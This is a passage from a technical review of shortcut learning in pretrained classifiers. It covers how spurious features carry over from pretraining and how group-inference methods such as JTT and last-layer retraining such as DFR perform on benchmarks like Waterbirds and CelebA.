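The shortcut "a square means a dog" is more likely to carry over through a part of the representation that responds to both features than as a complete rule, because fine-tuning starts with a new last layer. Suppose one number in the representation is d(x) + q(x), where d is 1 for a dog and q is 1 for a square. If the new task includes dogs, the last layer gives this number a positive weight because of d, so adding a square to a picture of a cat raises the score for "dog" as much as a real dog would. Fine-tuning the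 whole network on data where squares are equally common in every class can separate d from q. If the representation is frozen, the last layer can only give this number less weight or use other numbers to cancel the effect of the square.

### Inherited sensitivity to natural features

Salman and colleagues ran similar tests with natural features. In one, they pretrained a network to tell dogs from cats, using photographs in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on 485 pictures of dogs and 485 of cats, none with people. The network was still highly sensitive to people, even when they fine-tuned all its layers.

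Another test used CelebA faces, and the task was to tell old from young. The pretraining set contained 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women, so a rule based on gender would be right 80 percent of the time. After full fine-tuning on 2,500 faces from each of these four groups, the network still relied on gender more than a network pretrained on balanced faces did, although full fine-tuning had removed the effect of the yellow square. One possible reason is that age and gender affect many of the same parts of a face, which would make them harder to separate than a dog and a square. Another is that the fine-tuning was short, at about 200 weight updates (20 epochs of 10,000 images in batches of 1,024).

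Salman and colleagues also compared random weights with ordinary ImageNet weights. ImageNet has classes for tennis balls and chain-link fences, while CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of animals and vehicles, has neither. When the researchers pasted a yellow circle or a fence pattern over CIFAR-10 test images, networks that had started from ImageNet weights strongly favoured particular classes, while networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights did not. This sensitivity therefore came from pretraining, and full fine-tuning did not remove it.

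### Why clean data can leave a shortcut in place

A simple argument explains how this can happen. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LEVI*, attribute it to Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*. Take a linear model with the score

w₁ · s(x) + w₂ · c(x),

where s is the shortcut, c is the core feature and pretraining has left w₁ at some value other than zero. For each example, the gradient for w₁ is the model's error multiplied by s(x). If the shortcut is absent from the fine-tuning data, s(x) is zero every time, and so is the gradient. The model can learn the core feature perfectly while w₁ keeps its old value, which affects the score again as soon as the shortcut reappears.

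Salman and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. Each update to a linear model is a combination of the training inputs, so fine-tuning can't change the weights in any direction at right angles to all of them. The dataset of dogs and cats had 970 pictures, each with 150,528 numbers, so a linear model fine-tuned on it would have at least 149,558 independent directions in which its weights could not change.

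The argument requires the shortcut to be absent. If it is present but uncorrelated with the label, fine-tuning does reduce w₁. Suppose that s and c are each +1 or −1, that c is the label and that all four combinations are equally common. With the logistic loss, the push that moves a positive w₁ towards zero is then

½ · [σ(w₁ − w₂) − σ(−w₁ − w₂)],

where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. For w₁ = 2, this is 0.38 when w₂ is zero but only 0.023 when w₂ has grown to 5. The correction is therefore strongest before the model has learned the core feature, and becomes about sixteen times weaker once the model uses that feature confidently. This could be another reason why balanced faces failed to remove the reliance on gender.

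This argument doesn't hold exactly for deep networks, because they share weights between features. Training on images of dogs without people can still change how a network responds to people. This fits the smaller effect that Salman and colleagues found when they trained the whole network.

Other evidence suggests that inherited shortcuts are often easy to correct. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) also found that fine-tuned networks can inherit biases from pretraining, but relatively small changes to the fine-tuning data corrected them, often with almost no loss of performance. Making such changes requires knowing what the shortcut is. Roh and colleagues raise this objection to Xue and colleagues' remedy, which uses group-balanced data.

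Inherited shortcuts can also add to those in the new data. Roh and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to use backgrounds in pretraining and may come to depend on both background and colour when fine-tuned on pictures of mostly white ducks. They also report that a language model fine-tuned to recommend films and products did worse under changed conditions than either the original pretrained model or a model trained from random weights. A combination of inherited and new shortcuts would explain this result, but the comparison doesn't identify the features responsible.

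### Audits of existing models

Salman and colleagues added the yellow square themselves, so they knew its source. Researchers who audit a finished model have to infer a shortcut's source from the model's behaviour.

An early large audit, by Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, covered 42 image models. Paid annotators judged whether the features most predictive of each ImageNet class belonged to the object itself. In 357 of the 1,000 classes, at least one of the top five did not. The researchers then added noise to the images, either outside the object or on it, and measured accuracy in each case. If A is the accuracy with noise outside the object, B the accuracy with noise on it and m the average of the two, their measure of reliance on the object is

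(A − B) / (2 · min(m, 1 − m)).

The maximum score is 1, and a score of 0 means that noise reduces accuracy equally in both places. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had accuracies of 84.5 and 57.6 percent, which gives a score of 0.46. A transformer-based version of CLIP had accuracies of 69.3 and 58.9 percent, which gives 0.14. Another CLIP transformer had the lowest score, 0.12. The average score was 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNets.

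Singla and colleagues tested CLIP without training it on ImageNet, by matching each image to captions that named the classes. Its low score must therefore come from pretraining or the captions. CLIP still recognised 58.9 percent of the objects through the noise, so the noise did not hide them. The score measures where noise affects a model most, which is only indirect evidence of how much the model uses the background.

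The audit also illustrates how pretraining can strengthen a shortcut. One feature, probably a mountain, was core for ImageNet's "valley" and "volcano" classes but a shortcut for "ski", "marmot" and "alpine ibex". A network that learns ImageNet has to represent mountains, so the feature is readily available if mountains are a shortcut in a later task.

In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) use a method called BEE to look for shortcuts in a classifier's weights. Because CLIP represents images and words in the same space, they could initialise a final layer with the representations of the class names, train it on ImageNet and see which unrelated concepts the weights had moved towards. The weights for "fire truck" had moved towards "firemen". They tested this on 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl, all of which the classifier labelled correctly.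 On another 1,000 pictures with firemen next to the peafowl, its accuracy was 5.3 percent, and it labelled 93.4 percent of them "fire truck" although no fire truck was visible.

The same pictures misled many networks trained in full on ImageNet. With firemen present, accuracy was 30.1 percent for a standard ResNet-50 and 4.6 percent for AlexNet, an older network. Păduraru and colleagues describe this as shortcuts persisting under full fine-tuning and transferring across models. They also conclude that these shortcuts come more from ImageNet than from CLIP's pretraining, because networks trained independently of CLIP share them. The peafowl result is therefore weak evidence on whether shortcuts are inherited from pretraining.

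Their full results include a more useful comparison between RegNetY-16GF trained on ImageNet alone and the same architecture first pretrained on photographs with hashtags (SWAG).

| Training of RegNetY-16GF | Accuracy, peafowl with firemen | Accuracy, Bernese mountain dog with shrimp |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only, original settings | 86.7% | 49.8% |
| ImageNet only, later settings | 98.7% | 83.5% |
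| SWAG, then only the last layer on ImageNet | 78.3% | 90.7% |
| SWAG, then the whole network on ImageNet | 99.6% | 78.2% |

Without the added objects, all four versions recognised at least 91.8 percent of the animals. Frozen SWAG features gave the worst result with firemen and the best with shrimp. The training settings alone changed accuracy on the dogs by 34 points. These two tests don't show that extra pretraining generally makes shortcuts stronger or weaker.

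Păduraru and colleagues also report CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds before any training on that dataset. When choosing between "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", CLIP is right on 84.2 percent of images on average but only 35.2 percent in the worst group. CLIP may have learned to link birds with their surroundings during pretraining, but the word "water" in "waterbird" could also draw it towards the background. A new last layer with random weights would not be affected by the wording.

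More recent audits examine models that answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out errors that seemed to come from shortcuts, such as taking an umbrella as a sign of rain when the sun is visible. The researchers then generated images with and without each suspected shortcut. They kept the 124 cases in which the shortcut lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

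The best of 15 models answered 37.9 percent of the 124 original questions correctly, less than the 40.7 percent expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64 and 85 percent. Using only questions that GPT-4o had failed exaggerates the difference, since other models may find the same questions hard. On newly generated images with the same shortcuts, the best score was 51.5 percent. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

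The fine-tuning results are more informative about pretraining. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on generated images for some of the shortcuts. Its accuracy on questions about other shortcuts rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent, though the held-out set had only about 25 of them. The model could evidently learn to use the relevant parts of an image without seeing examples of each shortcut, which suggests that pretraining had made many of the core features available. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, so some of the shortcuts had been useful there.

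### Inheriting a shortcut and learning it first

A network can inherit a shortcut from pretraining or learn it first during fine-tuning, and either can happen without the other. Most of the fine-tuning sets didn't contain the yellow square, so networks trained on them had no chance to learn it before the core feature. Such a network could follow the core feature from the first update and still make mistakes when a square appeared at test time. BERT relied on the added digits early in fine-tuning on MultiNLI, but it can't have inherited their link to the labels, because the researchers had assigned the digits themselves. Pretraining had at most made digits easy to recognise.

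For learning order, the important case is a shortcut that is familiar from pretraining and also predicts the label in the new data, like the background in Waterbirds. Roh and colleagues explicitly leave such cases aside. An audit of a finished model can't show which feature the model learned first. A model that ends up relying on firemen may have learned them before fire trucks, after them or at the same time.

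The planted square would allow a direct test, but none of these studies ran one. Researchers could fine-tune two networks, one pretrained on ImageNet with squares and one without them, on data in which the square appears in 95 percent of the images in one class and 5 percent in the other. If they measured the core and shortcut correlations after every few updates, any difference between the networks early in training would be due to the inherited sensitivity.

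### Which feature pretraining should favour

In the kernel model, the learning order depends on how strong the core feature is relative to the shortcut, so the effect of pretraining depends on which of the two it strengthens more.

Pretraining should favour the core feature when the network must tell the core classes apart to do the pretraining task but gains little from representing the shortcut. ImageNet pretraining meets these conditions for the Domino images of vehicles and digits. Showing the core objects in varied surroundings during pretraining should also help, because the network is then less likely to merge an object and its usual background into one feature.

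Pretraining should favor the shortcut more when the pretraining labels depend on the shortcut and not on the core feature. The backgrounds in Waterbirds come from Places, a collection of scene photographs. A network pretrained to classify those scenes would need to represent forests and lakes but would have little need to distinguish a gull from a woodpecker. On Waterbirds, it should rely on the background earlier and for longer than a network pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining data in which the shortcut and the core feature nearly always occur together could have a similar effect, as with the dogs and people. Freezing the pretrained features would make either problem harder to correct.

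Pretraining on large, general collections of images will often strengthen both the intended feature and the shortcut. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, found that a linear layer could predict both the bird and the background well from frozen features on Waterbirds. With an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, standard training of the last layer gave 60.2 percent accuracy on the worst group, while training it on images with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds gave 82.9 percent. Much of the information about the birds was therefore already available, but the correlation in the training data led the last layer to use the background too. The two features were also entangled, especially in DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, where the researchers found no distinct set of numbers that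 responded mainly to the background.

When pretraining strengthens both the shortcut and the intended feature, the network can learn either one first. On SpuCoSun, the network learned the added objects faster despite its CLIP weights, probably because golf balls are easier to recognise than a category as varied as "recreational places".

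## Do a pretrained model's mistakes still reveal the minority groups?

Just Train Twice (JTT) looks for minority examples among the mistakes of a first model. Its published gains all came from pretrained networks, so the mistakes can still be useful after pretraining. On Waterbirds, the first model's errors included about half of the minority images and a slightly larger number of majority images. But class imbalance and tuning on group labels probably explain part of the gains. On CivilComments, the mistakes revealed the rarer class and very little about the shortcut. If a pretrained network uses the core feature early, its errors include fewer of the minority examples.

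### The algorithm and its results

Liu and colleagues train two models, one after the other:

1. Train an identification model with standard training for T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies. They form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that contains every example in the error set u times and every other example once.
4. Train a second model on the new set with standard training, and use it as the final classifier.

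With u = 1, the procedure reduces to standard training. The training set needs no group labels, but Liu and colleagues chose T, u and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set that had them.

The table compares JTT with standard training and with group DRO, which uses the group label of every training example to focus training on the group with the highest loss. The last three columns describe the error set and concern only the worst group, the one on which standard training did worst.

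| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, standard training | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the worst group that is in the error set | Worst group's share of the error set | Worst group's share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
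| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

JTT lowered average accuracy on all four datasets, by between 1.5 and 7.6 points. The image experiments started from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 and the text experiments from a pretrained BERT. Liu and colleagues report no runs from random weights, so their results show that JTT can work after pretraining, but not whether pretraining helped or hurt it.

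The identification model is not always stopped early. It trained for one epoch on CelebA and two on the text datasets, but on Waterbirds it trained for 60 epochs, or about 4,500 weight updates. Its learning rate on Waterbirds was a hundredth of the standard-training baseline's, and its penalty on large weights was 10,000 times as strong. The Waterbirds error set therefore contains the examples that a slowly trained, heavily regularized network still gets wrong after long training, which is only indirect evidence of what the network learned first.

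### Precision, recall and the effect of upweighting

Four scores describe how well an error set matches the true minority examples:

- Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the minority.
- Recall is the share of the minority that the error set contains.
- The Jaccard score is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.
- Containment, as Qiu and colleagues define it, is the same as precision.

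Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, 50 of them from the minority group. Model A follows the shortcut and misclassifies 40 minority images and 20 majority images. Model B uses the core feature earlier and misclassifies only 10 minority images and the same number of majority images as Model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Core correlation C | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Shortcut correlation S | 0.78 | 0.18 |
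| Precision | 40/60 = 0.67 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| Recall | 40/50 = 0.80 | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| Jaccard score | 40/70 = 0.57 | 10/70 = 0.14 |
| Minority share of total weight, u = 20 | 38% | 15% |

The minority starts with 5 percent of the total weight. With model A and u = 20, the minority's weight becomes 40 × 20 + 10 = 810 and the majority's becomes 20 × 20 + 930 = 1,330, so the minority's share rises to 810/2,140, or 38 percent. With model B, the majority's weight is the same but the minority's is only 10 × 20 + 40 = 240, so the minority's share rises to 240/1,570, or 15 percent.

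A larger u can't fully make up for a poor error set. As u grows, the examples outside the error set count for less, and the minority's share of the weight approaches the error set's precision. With model B, that share can never exceed 33 percent. Most of the minority's weight would also fall on the same 10 images, and the other 40 minority images would have almost no influence.

Model B is the better classifier because it already gets 80 percent of the minority images right. JTT is less necessary for a pretrained network that behaves like model B, and can also improve it less.

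### What the Waterbirds error set contained

Liu and colleagues report how much more common each group was in the error set than in the training data. These figures and the group sizes together give the approximate makeup of the error set. The last column applies their chosen factor, u = 100.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the group missed | Share of weight before upweighting | Share of weight after upweighting |
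|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 73% | 13% |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 68 | 37% | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 49 | 88% | 1% | 16% |

For both minority groups together, the error set has a precision of about 0.46, a recall of 0.49 and a Jaccard score of 0.31. The high recall in Liu and colleagues' table comes from the smallest group. The error set missed almost two thirds of the other minority group, landbirds on water.

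On the training images, the same numbers give correlations of about 0.56 for S and about 0.31 for C. When this pretrained network produced the error set, its predictions therefore followed the background more than the bird. The background also affected its predictions within each class. The network misclassified 13 percent of the waterbirds on water but 88 percent of those on land, and a general tendency to predict "landbird" could not cause that difference.

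Most of the majority-group images in the error set were waterbirds, the rarer class. Upweighting the error set raised waterbirds' share of the total training weight from 23 to 64 percent, so JTT changed the balance between the classes as well as the link between bird and background.

### Why the method gains: what the evidence can separate

A preference for the shortcut is only one possible source of JTT's gains. Class imbalance, the use of group labels to choose settings, and poor generalisation from very few minority examples could also contribute.

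Class imbalance matters. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.7 percent, even though the shortcut works for those images. They also used the true group labels to upweight only the minority images. Although this identified the minority images with perfect precision and recall, worst-group accuracy was only 75.9 percent on Waterbirds and 57.2 percent on CelebA, compared with 86.7 and 81.1 percent for JTT.

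This may be because waterbirds make up 23 percent of the minority images, the same share as in the whole training set, so upweighting the minority leaves the classes as unequal as before. JTT's error set is less accurate, but upweighting it happened to correct the imbalance. Group labels are still more useful than errors if a method uses them to weight each group separately, as group DRO's results show.

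CivilComments is the extreme case. Toxic comments that mention an identity were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, while non-toxic comments that mention an identity were less than a tenth as common. Toxic comments are about 11 percent of the data, so an error set containing all of them and nothing else would produce a factor of about 9. The identification model must therefore have called nearly every comment non-toxic, making its error set close to a list of the toxic comments. Upweighting that set with u = 6 brings the two classes near balance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO on this dataset, which fits the effects of class balancing that LaBonte and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

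MultiNLI provides a cleaner test because its three labels are about equally common. The published figures imply that the identification model missed about 30 percent of all training pairs. Its errors followed the negation shortcut:

| True relation between the sentences | Missed, with a negation word | Missed, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 6% | 41% |
| Neutral | 67% | 33% |
| Second follows from first | 35% | 22% |

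So BERT had learned to associate negation with contradiction, despite its pretraining. But the worst group, neutral pairs with a negation word, made up only 2.2 percent of the error set, and JTT gained just 4.7 points. A shortcut can visibly affect a model's mistakes even when those mistakes don't precisely identify the minority groups.

**Tuning on group labels** also matters. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5 percent on Waterbirds and 40.6 percent on CelebA. Both figures are lower than those for standard training with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy. Relatively few labels were enough for tuning. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, 119 images, JTT reached 86.9 percent worst-group accuracy, but with half that many it reached only 76.0 percent.

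Standard training can benefit from the same labels. Joshi and colleagues searched over a wider range of settings and reached 78.7 percent worst-group accuracy on CelebA with standard training, compared with Liu and colleagues' 47.2 percent. Their JTT result was 81.5 percent, almost the same as the original, so JTT's advantage over standard training shrank from 34 points to 3. On Waterbirds it shrank from 14 points to 3, which is within the spread between runs. Some of the original advantage therefore seems to come from a weak baseline. The stronger CelebA baseline had an average accuracy of 83.4 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for Liu and colleagues' baseline, so its higher worst-group accuracy came with lower average accuracy, much as JTT's does.

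Poor generalisation is the hardest cause of mistakes to distinguish from reliance on the shortcut. A network could misclassify waterbirds on land because it uses the background, or because 56 examples are too few to learn what such birds look like. Giving those images more weight could help in either case.

Liu and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation, that JTT works by finding especially informative images. They replaced every image in the Waterbirds error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The number of images from each group mattered, not which images they were. None of these experiments tests scarcity itself. Such a test would involve training the same network on equally small numbers of birds on each background, so that the background no longer predicted the label. Any remaining errors would be due to the lack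 of examples.

The length of training also complicates the comparison, because a network no longer misclassifies the minority examples it has memorised. In one variant, Liu and colleagues recomputed the error set from the second model as it trained. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1 percent when they did this every 10 epochs and 88.6 percent when they did it every 50.

### A slower shortcut makes pretrained models' errors less useful

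Joshi and colleagues ran the most relevant controlled comparison. They used their CLIP-pretrained network and the two versions of SpuCoSun, one with a single kind of added object (the fast shortcut) and the other with three kinds (the slow shortcut).

Besides JTT, they tested two other methods that infer groups from a first model. SPARE clusters the examples in each class by the model's outputs early in training. EIIL looks for a split of the training data that makes the relation between the model's outputs and the labels differ as much as possible between the parts. Group balancing uses the true groups, so its results show what accurate inference could achieve.

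| Method | Worst-group accuracy, fast shortcut | Worst-group accuracy, slow shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The slower shortcut did less harm under standard training, but JTT was worse at correcting it. JTT was within a point of group balancing when the shortcut was fast and 14 points behind when it was slow. SPARE went from slightly ahead of group balancing to 8 points behind. Joshi and colleagues found that the methods placed a larger fraction of minority images in the majority groups when the shortcut was slow. They attribute this to the network's early reliance on the core feature, which makes its early predictions a poorer guide to the groups.

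Pretraining that strengthens the core feature should have a similar effect, but this is an inference, because the experiment changed the shortcut and kept the starting weights the same. The damage also depends on the method. EIIL's accuracy did not fall with the slow shortcut, though it was still 4 points below that of group balancing.

The inference methods still improved greatly on standard training. Even with the slow shortcut, JTT nearly doubled worst-group accuracy. On SpuCoAnimals, also with CLIP weights, it raised worst-group accuracy from 39.0 to 57.4 percent, compared with 69.9 percent for group balancing. A pretrained network's errors can therefore be useful, but they lack much of the information that true group labels would provide.

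### Error sets epoch by epoch

Qiu and colleagues paused the first model after every epoch, inferred the minority group and compared it with the true one. They tested JTT, SPARE and two rankings of the training examples, one by loss and the other by disagreement between the first model and a model trained after it. Two last-layer methods, SELF and AFR, build on similar signals. For the rankings, Qiu and colleagues selected exactly as many examples as there were in the true minority, which a user without group labels could not do.

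JTT and SPARE found the minority examples well when both features were parities and the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature, because the network then went through a clear shortcut phase. They did poorly on a staircase dataset in which the shortcut was only slightly simpler, and on the harder Domino images described earlier.

| | Hard staircase | Hard Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut and core feature | Staircases of degree 10 and 14 | Trucks/cars and cats/dogs |
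| Correlation strength λ | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Best Jaccard score at any epoch | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| Core correlation, balanced data | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Core correlation, standard training | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| Core correlation, four debiasing methods | −0.31 to 0.28 | −0.22 to 0.15 |
| Worst-group accuracy after upweighting the best inferred group | 42% | 53% |

Every debiasing method left the network worse at recognising the core feature than standard training did. A negative core correlation means the final model was wrong on more than half of a balanced test set, which is worse than guessing between the two labels. One possible reason is that heavy weight on the first model's mistakes taught the second model to reverse predictions that had often been right.

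The Jaccard score alone doesn't explain these failures. JTT's own error set on Waterbirds had a score of about 0.31, yet worst-group accuracy rose by 14 points. When a ranking selects exactly the right number of examples, a score of 0.5 means a precision of 0.67, which would usually count as good. A low score is more damaging if the wrongly selected examples also upset the balance between classes or are especially hard to learn from.

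The experiments show that error-based inference can fail when a network learns the two features together. Pretraining could also cause a network to learn them together, but the experiments don't establish whether it does, because the staircase networks started from random weights and Qiu and colleagues do not state the starting weights for the group-inference runs on the hard Domino images.

They report poor Jaccard and containment scores on all the real datasets they tested and question whether the methods can improve a second model on those datasets. Liu and colleagues partly answer that doubt. On CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points, even though its error set was far more informative about class than about group. JTT can infer groups poorly and still improve worst-group accuracy if the gain comes from balancing the classes.

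Encouragingly, minority examples tended to have higher losses than majority examples in the rankings. This matches the kernel model's prediction that the loss on minority examples can stay higher even when the network classifies them correctly. Without group labels, though, it is hard to know how far down the ranking to look for minority examples.

### The minority-enrichment theorem

Recent work still assumes that networks follow the shortcut early. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, make the assumption explicit. They suppose that after a short first round of training, the network's prediction matches the shortcut with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small and the same for every group. The network is then wrong on a fraction ε of the majority and 1 − ε of the minority. By Bayes' rule, the precision of its error set is

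(1 − ε)(1 − λ) / [ελ + (1 − ε)(1 − λ)].

For λ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the precision is 72 percent, or about 14 times the minority's share of the data. The precision falls to 32 percent at ε = 0.1 and to 17 percent at ε = 0.2.

A single ε doesn't describe JTT's error set on Waterbirds well. The identification model missed 49 percent of the minority images and 3 percent of the majority, whereas the theorem requires these two rates to add up to 100 percent. The formula becomes more general with separate error rates, m for the minority and M for the majority:

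precision = (1 − λ)m / [(1 − λ)m + λM].

This exceeds the minority's share of the data whenever m is larger than M, which can happen even if the network doesn't follow the shortcut more than the core feature. In the earlier example, model B follows the core feature, but minority images are still almost seven times as common among its errors as in the training data. An enriched error set is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut was learned first. Recall is more informative, because if a network classifies most minority images correctly, most of them won't be in its error set.

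Garg and colleagues use the errors to build a tree of classifiers. After the first round of training, they split each class into an "easy" branch for the examples the network got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. They then train the network further with a separate output for each branch, and a new image is assigned to the class of the highest-scoring branch.

The networks for Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of skin-lesion images started from ImageNet weights, while those for the two handwritten-digit datasets were trained from scratch. On Waterbirds, after the first round, which lasted one epoch, worst-group accuracy was 18.6 percent and average accuracy was 59.9 percent. Half the birds of each class in the test set appear on each background, so a classifier that used only the background would get 50 percent right. One that always answered "landbird" would get about 78 percent.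 The network's average accuracy is closer to 50 percent, which suggests that it was relying heavily on the background, though these figures can't rule out a mixture of causes.

Garg and colleagues' final classifiers reached 88.0 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.1 percent on CelebA, with no group labels used for training or tuning. They chose settings by the lowest accuracy among the groups that the tree had inferred. This is better evidence than JTT's results that a pretrained network's errors can be useful on their own. However, the Waterbirds validation set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. A validation set with the same proportions as the training data would contain only 5 percent minority images, which could make choosing settings much harder.

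On test images, the hard branch for landbirds received 82.2 percent of the landbirds on water, while the easy branch kept 92.3 percent of the landbirds on land. These figures do not give the precision of the training error set. At the training set's proportions, 82.2 percent of the minority landbirds would be about 151 images. If even 5 percent of the majority landbirds also went to the hard branch, those 175 images would outnumber the minority ones.

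Garg and colleagues recognise that the method fails to isolate a minority whose features are easy to learn. In one example from their digit data, the task was to separate digits 0–4 from 5–9, with very few 8s in training. Standard training already reached 93.9 percent accuracy on the worst group, so the first round classified many 8s correctly and sent them to the easy branch. The tree's final worst-group accuracy was 93.7 percent, no better than standard training. This network started from random weights, but the method would have the same problem with a pretrained network that already recognises the minority's core features.

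### Signals that depend less on early mistakes

If pretraining shortens the shortcut phase, one response is to keep the first model in that phase longer. Learning from Failure (Nam et al., 2020) does this by training its first model with the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. This loss multiplies each example's usual cross-entropy gradient by p^q. At q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95 percent of its gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 32 percent. This shifts training toward examples the model already fits well. Liu and colleagues compared the method with JTT using the same pretrained networks, and it reached 78.0 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, below JTT's 86.7 percent.

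Garg and colleagues describe another approach, XRM, which trains two networks on separate halves of the training set and uses each network's confident mistakes on the other half. A network can't have memorised examples it never saw, so this removes one reason the error set might be empty. The method still depends on the networks using the shortcut.

GIC, which Han and Zou introduced in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024), trains a classifier for the shortcut. According to Garg and colleagues, it relies on that classifier's predictions varying when the data distribution changes. For example, if the link between background and bird is weaker in a second dataset, the difference can help identify the background as the shortcut. This method needs data in which the correlation differs, but it doesn't need the network to learn the shortcut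 first. JTT's results with true minority labels show that inferring the groups precisely helps only if the next step also handles class imbalance well.

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, use a pretrained model's mistakes before any fine-tuning. The images that a model such as CLIP misclassifies "zero-shot", from captions alone, can serve as likely minority examples. This avoids having to choose when to stop training, and the model can't have memorised the new training data during fine-tuning.

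Zero-shot errors reveal the associations that the model learned in pretraining, which may differ from those in the new data. They could not reveal a shortcut like the digits that Utama and colleagues added to MultiNLI. Even where the associations overlap, as they may on Waterbirds, the errors can be an imprecise way to identify minority images. By Păduraru and colleagues' figures, CLIP misclassifies 15.8 percent of Waterbirds images. At that rate, it would misclassify about 760 images in the training set. At most 240 of those could belong to the minority, so the precision could not exceed 32 percent.

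## Last-layer retraining with group-balanced data

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the form of last-layer retraining that uses group-balanced data, works only if a linear classifier can extract the core feature from the network's representation. Pretraining supplies almost all of that representation for Waterbirds, but a network can learn most of it for CelebA from the training images. There is less reason to expect DFR to work on medical images, because they look little like the pretraining data and the datasets are often small.

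### The procedure

Kirichenko and colleagues, who introduced DFR, proceed in five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set with standard training, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer, and record the representation of each held-out example.
3. Build a balanced set from all the held-out examples in the smallest group and equally many random ones from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to this set, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that sets many of them to exactly zero.
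5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

The held-out examples come from the benchmark's validation set. On Waterbirds, the smallest validation groups have 133 images, so each balanced set has 532 images, far fewer than the 2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50 representation. The penalty therefore matters, and removing it lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9 percent to 87.7 percent. Kirichenko and colleagues tune only the penalty's strength.

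The earlier toy case shows why balancing works. The first training step on biased data gave the score 3.6 s(x) + c(x), which follows the background s(x) and not the bird c(x). On balanced data, the average product of the background and the label is zero, so the first step changes only the weight on the bird. The score is then proportional to c(x), which is right for every image.

### Results against standard training and group DRO

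| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches group DRO except on MultiNLI, where it is three points behind. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, while DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. However, DFR also trains on that set, which gives it additional minority examples. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the 56 in the training set.

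Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much the held-out data matter by taking the balanced set from the training data instead. In another variant, they removed minority groups from the first stage and used them only to fit the last layer.

| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Training data | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
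| Training data, with minority groups left out of the first stage | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the network did better if it had not already trained on the minority examples. This is probably because a network memorises the few it sees, which makes their representations easier to classify than those of new minority examples. A last layer fitted to the memorised examples then learns too little about the core feature.

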